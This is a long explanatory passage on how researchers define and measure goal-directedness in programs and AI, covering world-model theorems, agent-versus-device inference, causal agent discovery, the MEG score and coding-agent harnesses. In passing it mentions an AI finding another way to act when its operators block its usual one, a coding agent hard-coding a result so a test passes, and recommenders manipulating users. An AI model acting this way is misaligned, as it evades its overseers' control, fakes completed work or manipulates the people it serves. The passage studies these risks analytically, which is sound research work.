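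The reader is describing a kind of problem and Flint a kind of physical process, and each seems right about their own subject. Shah's test is about the process, so the algebraic program passes only if something in its surroundings supplies the persistence. For example, if a scheduler runs the program every night, the program restores the right answer whenever someone has overwritten it, as the payroll run does.

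### Selection and control

Demski drew a related distinction in 2019 between selection and control. A selection process can generate many candidates, evaluate each one and discard the bad ones before committing to a choice. A control process acts on the one world it is in, and can't take back a move to see how another would have turned out. For example, a route planner that compares a thousand routes is selecting, while a driver who keeps the car in its lane is controlling.

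The minimax program both selects and controls, because it chooses among imagined continuations in order to control a real game. The square-root program is hard to classify. It adjusts a single stored number, as a controller would, but a bad estimate does no harm and the program can discard it on the next pass. The algebraic solver does neither, and one reader of Flint's essay put it in a third category, direct solution, in which a program depends entirely on an internal model of the problem and never tries anything out.

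Much of the disagreement between the 2019 definition and Flint's comes from the difference between selection and control. The 2019 definition is about internal search, which is selection, while Flint's is about a tendency that survives disturbances, which a good controller produces. Shah's test is about control, since it concerns what happens to the environment, and it gives credit for selection only when selection improves control. For example, a program gets no credit for finding an excellent plan that nobody reads, because the plan doesn't change the environment.

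### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

If everything that behaved like an agent also worked like one, tests of behavior and tests of internal workings would pick out the same programs, and the difference between them would matter little. Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like architecture. He suggested a rough description of such an architecture: a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

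Garrabrant didn't think the giant lookup table was a direct counterexample, though it looks like one. Perhaps the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent is to use something agent-like to find it. Even if a program printed every possible table, someone would still have to pick out the good one. His longer conjecture was therefore that the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to an observer's attention.

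He mostly expected the answer to be no, and hoped that trying to prove it would at least clarify the terms. He also noticed a tension with Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If some simple feature of the code always went with agent-like behaviour, checking for that feature would seem to be such a procedure.

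A reader gave the example of the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Either the wasp isn't an agent, or it is part of a larger agent whose search took place over generations of ancestral wasps. Garrabrant wanted his notion of architecture to be broad enough to include evolution, though he suspected that evolution alone might not get much beyond wasps without producing creatures that optimize internally.

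For ordinary software, the long conjecture is true but unhelpful. The person who wrote the thermostat program had a model of the room, a goal, and several possible rules to choose from. The same goes for the program that prints "hello". Every hand-written program has an agent in its history, so the conjecture can't distinguish the programs that behave like agents from the rest.

Psychologists have had more success inferring structure from behaviour. According to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, they have spent more than 50 years studying the difference between habits, which are quick and inflexible, and goal-directed behaviour, which takes deliberation but adapts. In a classic experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses much less when it next has access to the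 lever, it had been pressing to get the food, whereas if it keeps pressing, it had been acting out of habit. The two kinds of rat behave alike until the food becomes unappealing. Nobody thinks that rats contain a complete lookup table, although one could imitate either kind.

### What success at many goals requires

Behaviour does constrain one part of Garrabrant's architecture, the world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

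The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state completely and makes no random choices. It takes a goal as input, which can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

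The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and it must first choose between two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens on at most r of its next ten pushes. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better button |
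|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An observer who sees the robot switch buttons between 6 and 7 can work out that the door opens on between 64% and 74% of pushes, without ever seeing it open. More pushes would narrow this range. The range is wider when the robot is less competent. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the wrong button at 6 and 7, but not at 5 or 8.

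Doing this for every state and action gives a complete model. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the observer's estimate. For any depth above 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 901. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound on the error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

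Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have a model. It can be perfect at these goals while revealing nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action.

The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

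People often take Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues think it shows much less, because the "model" can be a rule to take the same action in every state. By that standard, the "hello" program could count as a model of its chair factory.

### What the theorem leaves open

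The new theorem is about information, and Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The observer in the proof looks only at which action the agent chooses for each goal. A giant lookup table with the right entries would choose the same actions, so it contains a world model in the same sense. The theorem therefore establishes the first item on Garrabrant's list, but doesn't show whether the program searches. It also doesn't require the program to store a goal, because the goals come from outside.

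The theorem also doesn't apply to most ordinary software. A thermostat program can't take the goal "open the door more than six times in ten", and a sorting routine has only one goal. Because the theorem assumes success at many tasks, it is relevant to Shah's measure of generality rather than to his yes-or-no test, which requires success at only one. If a program can solve a long list of varied, multi-step tasks in one environment, it must contain a great deal of information about that environment.

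The recovered model is normally a model of the real environment. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model of the world, the same method recovers that model. If Alice made enough bets about her button, her choices would show that she thinks it creates paintings.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions by extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that make random choices. For agents that choose randomly, the proof requires δ to be below one half. In the door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose its button succeeds half the time whatever r is. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so the robot would meet the standard at δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. When δ is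 below one half, the model can still be recovered from an agent that chooses randomly, but less accurately. At depth 101, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed error is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that makes no random choices.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with a good average score on certain families of prediction tasks must keep a structured internal memory. Roughly, if two situations call for clearly different predictions, the agent can't do well while its memory is in the same state for both. This rules out a program with no memory wherever the current input isn't enough to make the prediction, but it doesn't rule out a lookup table if the program keeps track of its place in the table.

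### Goals that a program stores

The remaining item on Garrabrant's list is the goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes criteria and intervention-based tests to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". It places systems on a continuum from simple dynamical systems to living things and current AI, and argues that the distinction affects when to call a system an agent and who should be responsible for what it does.

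One possible distinction is whether a system stores its target and stabilizes what it stores. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom, but no part of the ball stores where the bottom is. The thermostat program stores its target, since changing the 20 in its memory to 25 changes the temperature at which the room settles. But it doesn't stabilize that target, because nothing will change the 25 back to 20. A large Kubernetes cluster usually keeps several synchronized copies of the state its users have declared, so the target survives the loss of one copy.

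*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives a reason not to expect every goal to be represented inside the system. It describes a hypothetical mouse that learns to find cheese in a grid but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, the mouse reliably heads for it, although nothing in its head represents cheese. Its goal therefore depends partly on what the grid contains. The paper adds that two systems can pursue the same goal by radically different means, so a method that detects the goal by examining the inside of one system may fail on the other.

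An agent can also have a goal that its behaviour does not reveal. For example, an agent with a wrong map may never reach its destination, even though every step makes sense given the map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes a map of a grid from a language model's internal activity, and checks the model's moves against both that map and the real grid. An agent with a wrong map of the grid would fail Shah's test there, and could pass it only in another environment that happened to match its map.

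### What an outside test can establish

For ordinary software, a behavioural test can answer the questions people most often have. It can show whether a program brings a room to 20 degrees or a ledger to its correct balances, and which starting states and disturbances it can handle. It can also show what happens without the program. Testing does not require access to the code, and for a program with a million lines it may be more reliable than reading the code.

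A program's behavior in one environment can't show why it does what it does, and this is true of ordinary software as well as AI. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. In the laboratory, the software looked like part of a system for keeping emissions within the legal limit. Researchers who had driven the cars on ordinary roads found far higher emissions, so testing in a wider range of environments was enough to reveal what the software did.

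But the road tests could not establish intent, because a programming mistake that switched the emissions controls off at the wrong times would have produced the same measurements. Reading the code helps, since it is hard to accidentally write a routine that recognizes an emissions test. The intent belonged to people at Volkswagen, which pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The engine software had no wish to deceive anyone, although it would pass Shah's test for the target of getting dirty cars through inspections.

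## Can goal-directedness be measured?

An engineer who had never seen Volkswagen's code could have predicted the cars' emissions fairly well by assuming that the software was trying to pass official tests. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose idea McGregor and colleagues formalized, thinks that a system has goals to the extent that assumptions like this predict its behaviour, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to the goal. His test also allows degrees, because one assumption can predict better than another. Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind and several universities have turned the idea into procedures that produce a verdict or a number.

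### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Someone who takes the design stance uses how the system was designed to operate, as most people do when they predict when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires.

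*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases based on Dennett's. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola and not another path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a lot. Hubinger's definition would exclude the network because it doesn't search, but Dennett's test doesn't require search.

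McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as something an observer can choose to adopt, not a property of the system. They also accept that several different sets of goals and beliefs can fit the same system. They leave open whether a thermostat is truly an agent and ask only in what sense it behaves like one.

### An agent model against a mechanical one

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of model of the same behaviour. A device model links inputs directly to outputs. An agent model contains a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. The observer gives the two kinds equal odds at the start, then works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each. If its probability is G under the agent models and D under the device models, Bayes' rule gives

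P(agent) = G / (G + D).

G and D are weighted averages over many models, so the observer doesn't have to guess the right goal or rule in advance.

The researchers tested this on an object in a grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. Their device models could respond only to the object's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion ways to assign one of four moves to each. The agent models had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and took the shortest route except for an unknown proportion of mistakes.

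The table shows how well each kind of model predicted six paths. The figures are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

| What the object did | Device models | Agent models | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
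| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the object that went straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 means its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. The object that took a roundabout route also counts as an agent, because a device model would have explained its path even less well.

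The fifth result depends on letting the agent models change goals partway. Without this, their figure rises to 92.14 and the device models do better, so an observer who assumes that agents never change goals would mistake this agent for a device. In the last result, the method gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving object is a device, but neither kind of model predicts it well. The method compares only these two explanations, so the 92% means only that the device explanation is the less bad of the two.

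Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version in which the device models include every rule that a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter ones. A device can then contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a program that turns goals into actions to the description. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed amount, however long someone watches. The researchers suggest also penalizing rules that take a long time to compute. The distinction between agents and devices then depends partly on how much computation the observer allows.

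### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They also point out that compression is not very informative about a system with only a few possible behaviours, because every description of it is already short.

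"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%.

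If experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, those two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. To test whether the mouse can adapt, the experimenters have to keep the new conditions in place over many trials so that it has a chance to learn about them.

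To find agents in an unfamiliar system, an experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and checks whether the other responds. The variables include both events and the rules that govern them, such as how slippery the ice is when a mouse crosses it to reach cheese. A response counts as a decision only if it depends on its consequences. If the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the cheese's position.

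The same method can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. This helps solve Scheffler's problem that a system reaching its goal also reaches many other states.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best choice available, and another excludes some cases in which two agents share a goal. If a robot is helping a person to get what the person wants, the procedure wrongly attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Shah's caveat about human users concerns this kind of partnership, so the procedure can't yet be used to measure how much the program, rather than its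 user, directs what happens.

### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to a program trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't change.

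They admit that considering how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from their makers. For classifying programs, though, this approach has the same drawback as Garrabrant's conjecture, because nearly all software has a programmer who would have written it differently for a different purpose.

A thermostat could meet the definition without its designer's help if it tested its own wiring. Suppose the room is at 10 degrees and the program sends "on" for a minute. With normal wiring, the room warms to 12.5 degrees. With reversed wiring, it cools to 9.5, and the program can swap its signals from then on. If it repeats the test every day, it will adapt whenever an electrician changes the wiring. This takes only a few extra lines of code, and the program still has no plan and no model of the room beyond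 the effect of one switch.

Other researchers have adopted this approach. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on it.

### Goal-directedness as a quantity

The causal definition gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go back to prediction and define a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They first choose which variables count as the system's decisions and what goal it might have. They then build a set of model agents that pursue this goal with different degrees of success. Each model is as random as it can be while still reaching its level of success, so that it contains no other assumptions about the system. The score shows how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than pure chance does. For one decision with k options, it is

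MEG = max over models m of the average of [ln m(choice) − ln(1/k)],

where m(choice) is the probability that model m gave to the choice the system actually made. For several decisions, the terms for each one are added before taking the average.

Suppose that a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it with probability p. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability p, so the score is

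MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 75% of the time | 0.13 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so the top score of 0.69 nats is one bit. The score falls quickly as mistakes become more common. A mouse that is right three times out of four gets less than a fifth of the top score, because each of its choices is only weak evidence that it is after the cheese.

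A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than chance. They also prove that rescaling the goal's values doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

If nobody knows what a system's goal is, an observer can choose a set of target variables and look for the goal involving them that gives the highest score. For example, someone may suspect that a recommender is influencing people's preferences without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one variable only through another, it scores at least as highly for the intermediate variable. A thermostat that softens butter by warming the air will therefore score at least as highly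 for the air's temperature as for the butter's softness. The two scores may be equal, so some ambiguity about the target remains.

### A walk beside a cliff

The researchers tried the measure on a simulated agent in a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without going over a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it up one extra square.

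When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8. The researchers then made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three and four squares in each direction, and the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explain the general fall this way: more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The rise from 16.8 to 18.9 doesn't fit this explanation.

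When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the goal instead of supplying it, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The best policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so they seemed to be aiming only at those. The search can also miss the best-fitting goal, and the researchers note that its result is only a lower bound.

In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When a tenth of its moves were random, its score for the true goal was only 2.4, and when half were random, it was 0.20. The scores were probably low because the model agents make most of their mistakes where mistakes matter little, while this agent was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. A search over other goals found one for which the agent with a tenth of its moves random scored 26.1. A goal that the agent didn't have thus predicted its moves far better than its true goal. An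 observer who took the best-fitting goal to be the real one would have been wrong, even though the agent was fairly simple and its only fault was its random moves.

### One thermostat, several verdicts

The thermostat program from the earlier example shows how these methods differ from Shah's definition. Once the room has settled, its temperature alternates between about 19 and 21 degrees, so the program sends ten "on" signals and ten "off" signals in 20 minutes. The calculations below are new, but they use the researchers' formulas.

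To compare agents with devices, suppose a device model links each reading, to the nearest degree, to a signal. The formula in *Agents and Devices* gives ten identical responses to the same reading a probability of 1/11, so the whole record has a probability of 1/121. Suppose the agent models have seven equally weighted goals, which are to keep the room near 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 degrees. The program always sends the best signal for 20 degrees, and the formula gives 20 best choices in a row a probability of 1/21. Dividing by seven for the goal's weight gives 1/147. The other goals add almost nothing, so the probability that the program is an agent is 121/268, or 45%.

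This is close to Dennett's verdict that a thermostat is on the borderline, but the observer can easily change the result. If the only possible goals are 5, 20 and 35 degrees, the probability rises to 66%. With seven possible goals and 200 minutes of observation, it rises to 88%, although the program still behaves the same way. The agent models have one unknown error rate, while the device models have one for each reading, so the agent models are favoured more the longer the program behaves with perfect consistency.

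The result is clearer with MEG. Each minute the program chooses the signal that will leave the room closer to 20 degrees, so it gets the top score of 0.69 for that minute. But if the observer records only whether the room will be above freezing, the choice of signal makes no difference and the score is 0.

Now suppose an electrician has reversed the wiring and the room has cooled to 5 degrees. The program sends "on" every minute, which keeps the heater off. It always makes the worst choice for the goal of 20 degrees, so its MEG score is still 0.69 unless the observer uses the version of MEG with a minus sign.

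The calculated probability that the program is an agent is exactly 50%. The device models give its 20 identical signals a probability of 1/21. The program makes the best choice every time for the goal of 5 degrees and the worst choice every time for the other six goals. With only two signals to choose from, the agent formula gives both records a probability of 1/21, because it assigns the same prior probability to an error rate of 100% as to one of 0%.

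| Method | Normal wiring | Reversed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's definition | Passes | Still passes, because one suitable room is enough |
| Agent against device, seven goals | 45% agent | 50% agent |
| Causal definition, program alone | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Causal definition, program and designer | Agent | Agent, if the designer learns of the change |
| MEG, room temperature | 0.69 | 0.69, or −0.69 with a sign |

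Shah disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about the program alone because their definitions involve different changes. Flint's perturbations, which Shah's definition relies on, change the room's temperature but not the effects of the program's signals. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition concerns changes in those effects. An AI that finds another way to act when its operators block its usual one would meet the causal definition. That ability is closer to what worries people about goal-directed AI than the ability to warm a cold room.

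### What an observer has to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that results like these always depend on an observer's choices. They start from an account of agency in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. In their view, checking any of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call these choices together a reference frame.

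We can draw the boundary between a system and its environment in different places. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, we could define the thermostat as the program alone or as the program with its wiring and heater.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if an observer leaves a goal out of the model, their procedure labels whatever leads directly to that goal as the goal instead. Their analysis of a common type of learning system also finds two agents, one that acts and one that rates the actions, when it includes the system's internal parts, but only one agent when it leaves them out.

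MacDermott and colleagues described essentially the same mouse in two ways, with and without separate variables for the rules governing events. The procedure finds an agent only in the version with those variables. Because the two descriptions differ only in notation, this result is more troubling than an answer that changes with the observer's interests, which may be acceptable.

Every system fits some goal, so an observer needs a principle for excluding empty goals, and this makes goals depend on a frame. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Someone could say its goal is to do exactly that.

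Whether a program adapts depends on what counts as a change. The ordinary thermostat program sends a different signal when the room gets colder, but it never changes its rule. The version that tests its wiring seems to change its rule, but its code stays the same, so one could also say that it follows a single longer rule throughout. The causal definition can't be used to classify the program until it is clear what counts as a change.

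Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without formally defining a reference frame or proving that agency depends on one. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because they suggest that an observer might choose the frame that predicts or explains best. Drawing the thermostat's boundary around half its code and a nearby chair, for example, would make prediction much harder.

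### Cheese, black holes and missing goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further, arguing that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of its arguments concerning MEG are better than others.

One is about a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is as good as any other, so random wandering is indistinguishable from the best search for cheese. The paper concludes that, without further qualification, every agent is goal-directed towards things outside its influence. That may be a fair criticism of a definition in words, but the formula gives this mouse a score of 0. The paper acknowledges this but argues that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid. However, a score of 0 means that the mouse's choices provide no evidence of a goal, which is the right answer. The same reasoning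 applies to a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes.

The paper's better argument extends Scheffler's problem of too many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now or want to keep it for later. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities, but someone can always add a condition that no experiment has tested, so no finite set of experiments will leave only one description of the goal.

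Another argument concerns two mice after the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation doesn't work. Game theory can deal with such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This shows that goal-directedness can be very hard to measure, but it doesn't show that there is nothing objective to measure. The paper itself accepts that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

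Looking inside the system may not help either. The paper describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Two kinds of probe program were used to identify each network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they did no better than chance. The paper presents this as evidence that goals have no distinctive signature in the weights. However, the weights determine how a network responds to every input, so someone could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that these two kinds of probe could not identify the task from the weights.

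The paper's main philosophical argument starts from Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified whenever it helps to predict the system's behaviour. On this view, two different attributions can both be justified if each predicts well, and nothing further about the system determines which one is its real goal. A researcher who accepts Dennett's account therefore can't also claim that a score reveals a hidden property called goal-directedness.

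The paper accepts that the existing measures can be useful if researchers make clear the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. It favours studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents, without assuming beforehand that each agent has a goal. But someone running a simulation still has to decide what to record and what counts as persistence, so this approach needs a frame too.

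### Right and wrong answers within a frame

Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Neither is the passenger's real speed, but a claim about either can still be false, such as the claim that the passenger is walking at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage.

Claims about goal-directedness can be wrong in the same way. If the decisions are the thermostat program's signals and the target is how close the room will be to 20 degrees a minute later, the score is 0.69, and an observer who gets 0 has made a mistake. It is also a fact that the self-testing program responds to reversed wiring and the ordinary program doesn't.

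Some frames are also useless for comparing programs. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic program can get the top score if the target is its own outputs. This resembles the theorem that every such program is uniquely best at something. They solve this by choosing targets outside the program, such as states of its environment. A program can then score low, but a low score shows only that it isn't steering the things someone thought to measure.

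The order of these choices matters too, because someone who saw the thermostat program's results first could choose the list of goals, or the length of the observation, to make the program look more or less like an agent. Shah's definition has a similar weakness, as the "hello" factory shows. An observer who uses MEG without knowing the goal also takes the highest score from a range of goals, but those goals can involve only variables the observer has already chosen, so a program can still score zero.

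Once investigators agree on the variables, an experiment can settle a disagreement about whether a system is goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommenders from manipulating people by rewarding the recommenders for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. The proposal's supporters argued that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the model learned its predictions from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the system's recommendations. The system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from a source that doesn't depend on how people respond, the system wouldn't influence people in this way. Investigators could find out which is true by changing how simulated users respond, retraining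 the system and seeing whether its recommendations change.

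## Is a language model goal-directed, or only the system built around it?

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates the probability of each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Ordinary code picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. If someone describes a fault in a program, the model can write a correction, but it can't open the file, insert the correction or find out whether it works.

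Products sold as AI agents add these missing steps. A second program, often called a harness, sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as commands for reading files and running tests. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

### One coding task, step by step

In an invented example, a shop charges 10% tax, so an order for goods worth 100 with a coupon for 20 should cost (100 − 20) × 1.1 = 88. The shop's software adds the tax before subtracting the coupon, so it charges 100 × 1.1 − 20 = 90. The owner tells a coding agent to make the failing coupon test pass without breaking anything else. While the agent is working, a colleague saves her own copy of the pricing file, which has a new function for gift cards but still contains the old mistake.

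| Step | What the model outputs | What happens next | Order total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the tests | The coupon test fails, with 90 instead of 88 | 90 |
| 2 | A request to read the pricing file | The harness returns the file's contents | 90 |
| 3 | A corrected line | The harness writes it to the file | 88 |
| | Nothing | The colleague saves her copy over the file | 90 |
| 4 | A request to run the tests | The coupon test fails again | 90 |
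| 5 | A request to read the file | The harness returns the colleague's version | 90 |
| 6 | The same correction to that one line | The harness writes it and leaves the gift-card function alone | 88 |
| 7 | A request to run the tests | All the tests pass | 88 |
| 8 | A message that the work is finished | The loop ends | 88 |

The total returns to 88 after the colleague undoes the correction, so the whole arrangement is an optimizing system while it is running. Its target set comes mainly from the instruction and the test. If the owner changes the 88 in the test to 90, the same model and harness will leave the mistake alone. But the instruction doesn't fully specify the target. A line that returns 88 only for this order would also pass the test. Whether the model writes such a line depends on its training, so training supplies part of the target too.

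The harness and its tools supply the feedback. Nothing inside the model changes between steps 1 and 8, and it responds at step 5 to the colleague's interference only because the harness has sent it the new test result. But the corrections come from the model. A simple script in its place could have restored the file saved at step 3, but that would have deleted the gift-card function.

The state of such a system includes more than source files. *Returning to Development States* (2026), a paper on saving an agent's progress, notes that a coding agent may also install packages, fill databases and start services, all of which can affect what it does later. The colleague could therefore have disturbed the run without touching a file, by stopping a database that the tests use.

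A run can continue even after the conversation is lost, if saved files preserve the memory and another program restarts the agent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex plays long puzzle games. A supervising program restarts Codex if it crashes or shows no activity for 30 minutes. The new process starts with an empty conversation and an instruction to work out the situation from the saved files and the state of the game.

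### A model and its interface

In 2020, well before coding agents became common products, a reader described to Shah a very similar system, made up of a trained model and an interface. The reader added that the interface might be learned or written by hand.

The reader saw the pair as a problem for Shah's claim that deep learning would lead to AGI by first producing an optimizing AI. Most of the intelligence would be in the model, but the model would not be an optimizing AI until somebody added the interface. Shah answered that his claim was about the whole system.

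Shah's answer fits the coding example, where no single part brings the total back to 88. But each part can meet his definition on its own, so whether the model is goal-directed seems to depend on whether the loop is part of the program or the environment.

### Where the loop belongs

The harness can count as part of the program, along with the model, or as part of the environment, along with the files, the tests and the instruction. The program passes Shah's test either way, but a model that passes only with a helpful environment might deserve no more credit than the program that printed "hello" to the chair factory.

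The harness is much less helpful than the factory, though. It contains nothing about coupons or tax, and if we replaced the model with a program that prints "hello", the total would stay at 90. The same harness can also be used for thousands of other tasks. The model has the skill to choose corrections, even though it can't apply them.

A person can replace the harness by copying commands from a chat window into a terminal and pasting the results back. A plain chatbot therefore passes Shah's original test whenever a user does this. In the stricter version, a person sets the program up and then does nothing, so the chatbot fails because nobody runs its commands. Adding a harness makes the system pass the stricter version without any change to the model.

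A developer who tests a model only in a chat window learns little about how well it will stay on a task once someone else gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Anyone who publishes a model's weights has the same problem, since they can't know what software other people will build around it.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Shah was one of the authors. Their score is

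GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose that towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and that a model could average 17 if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If its towers average 16.5, it scores 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

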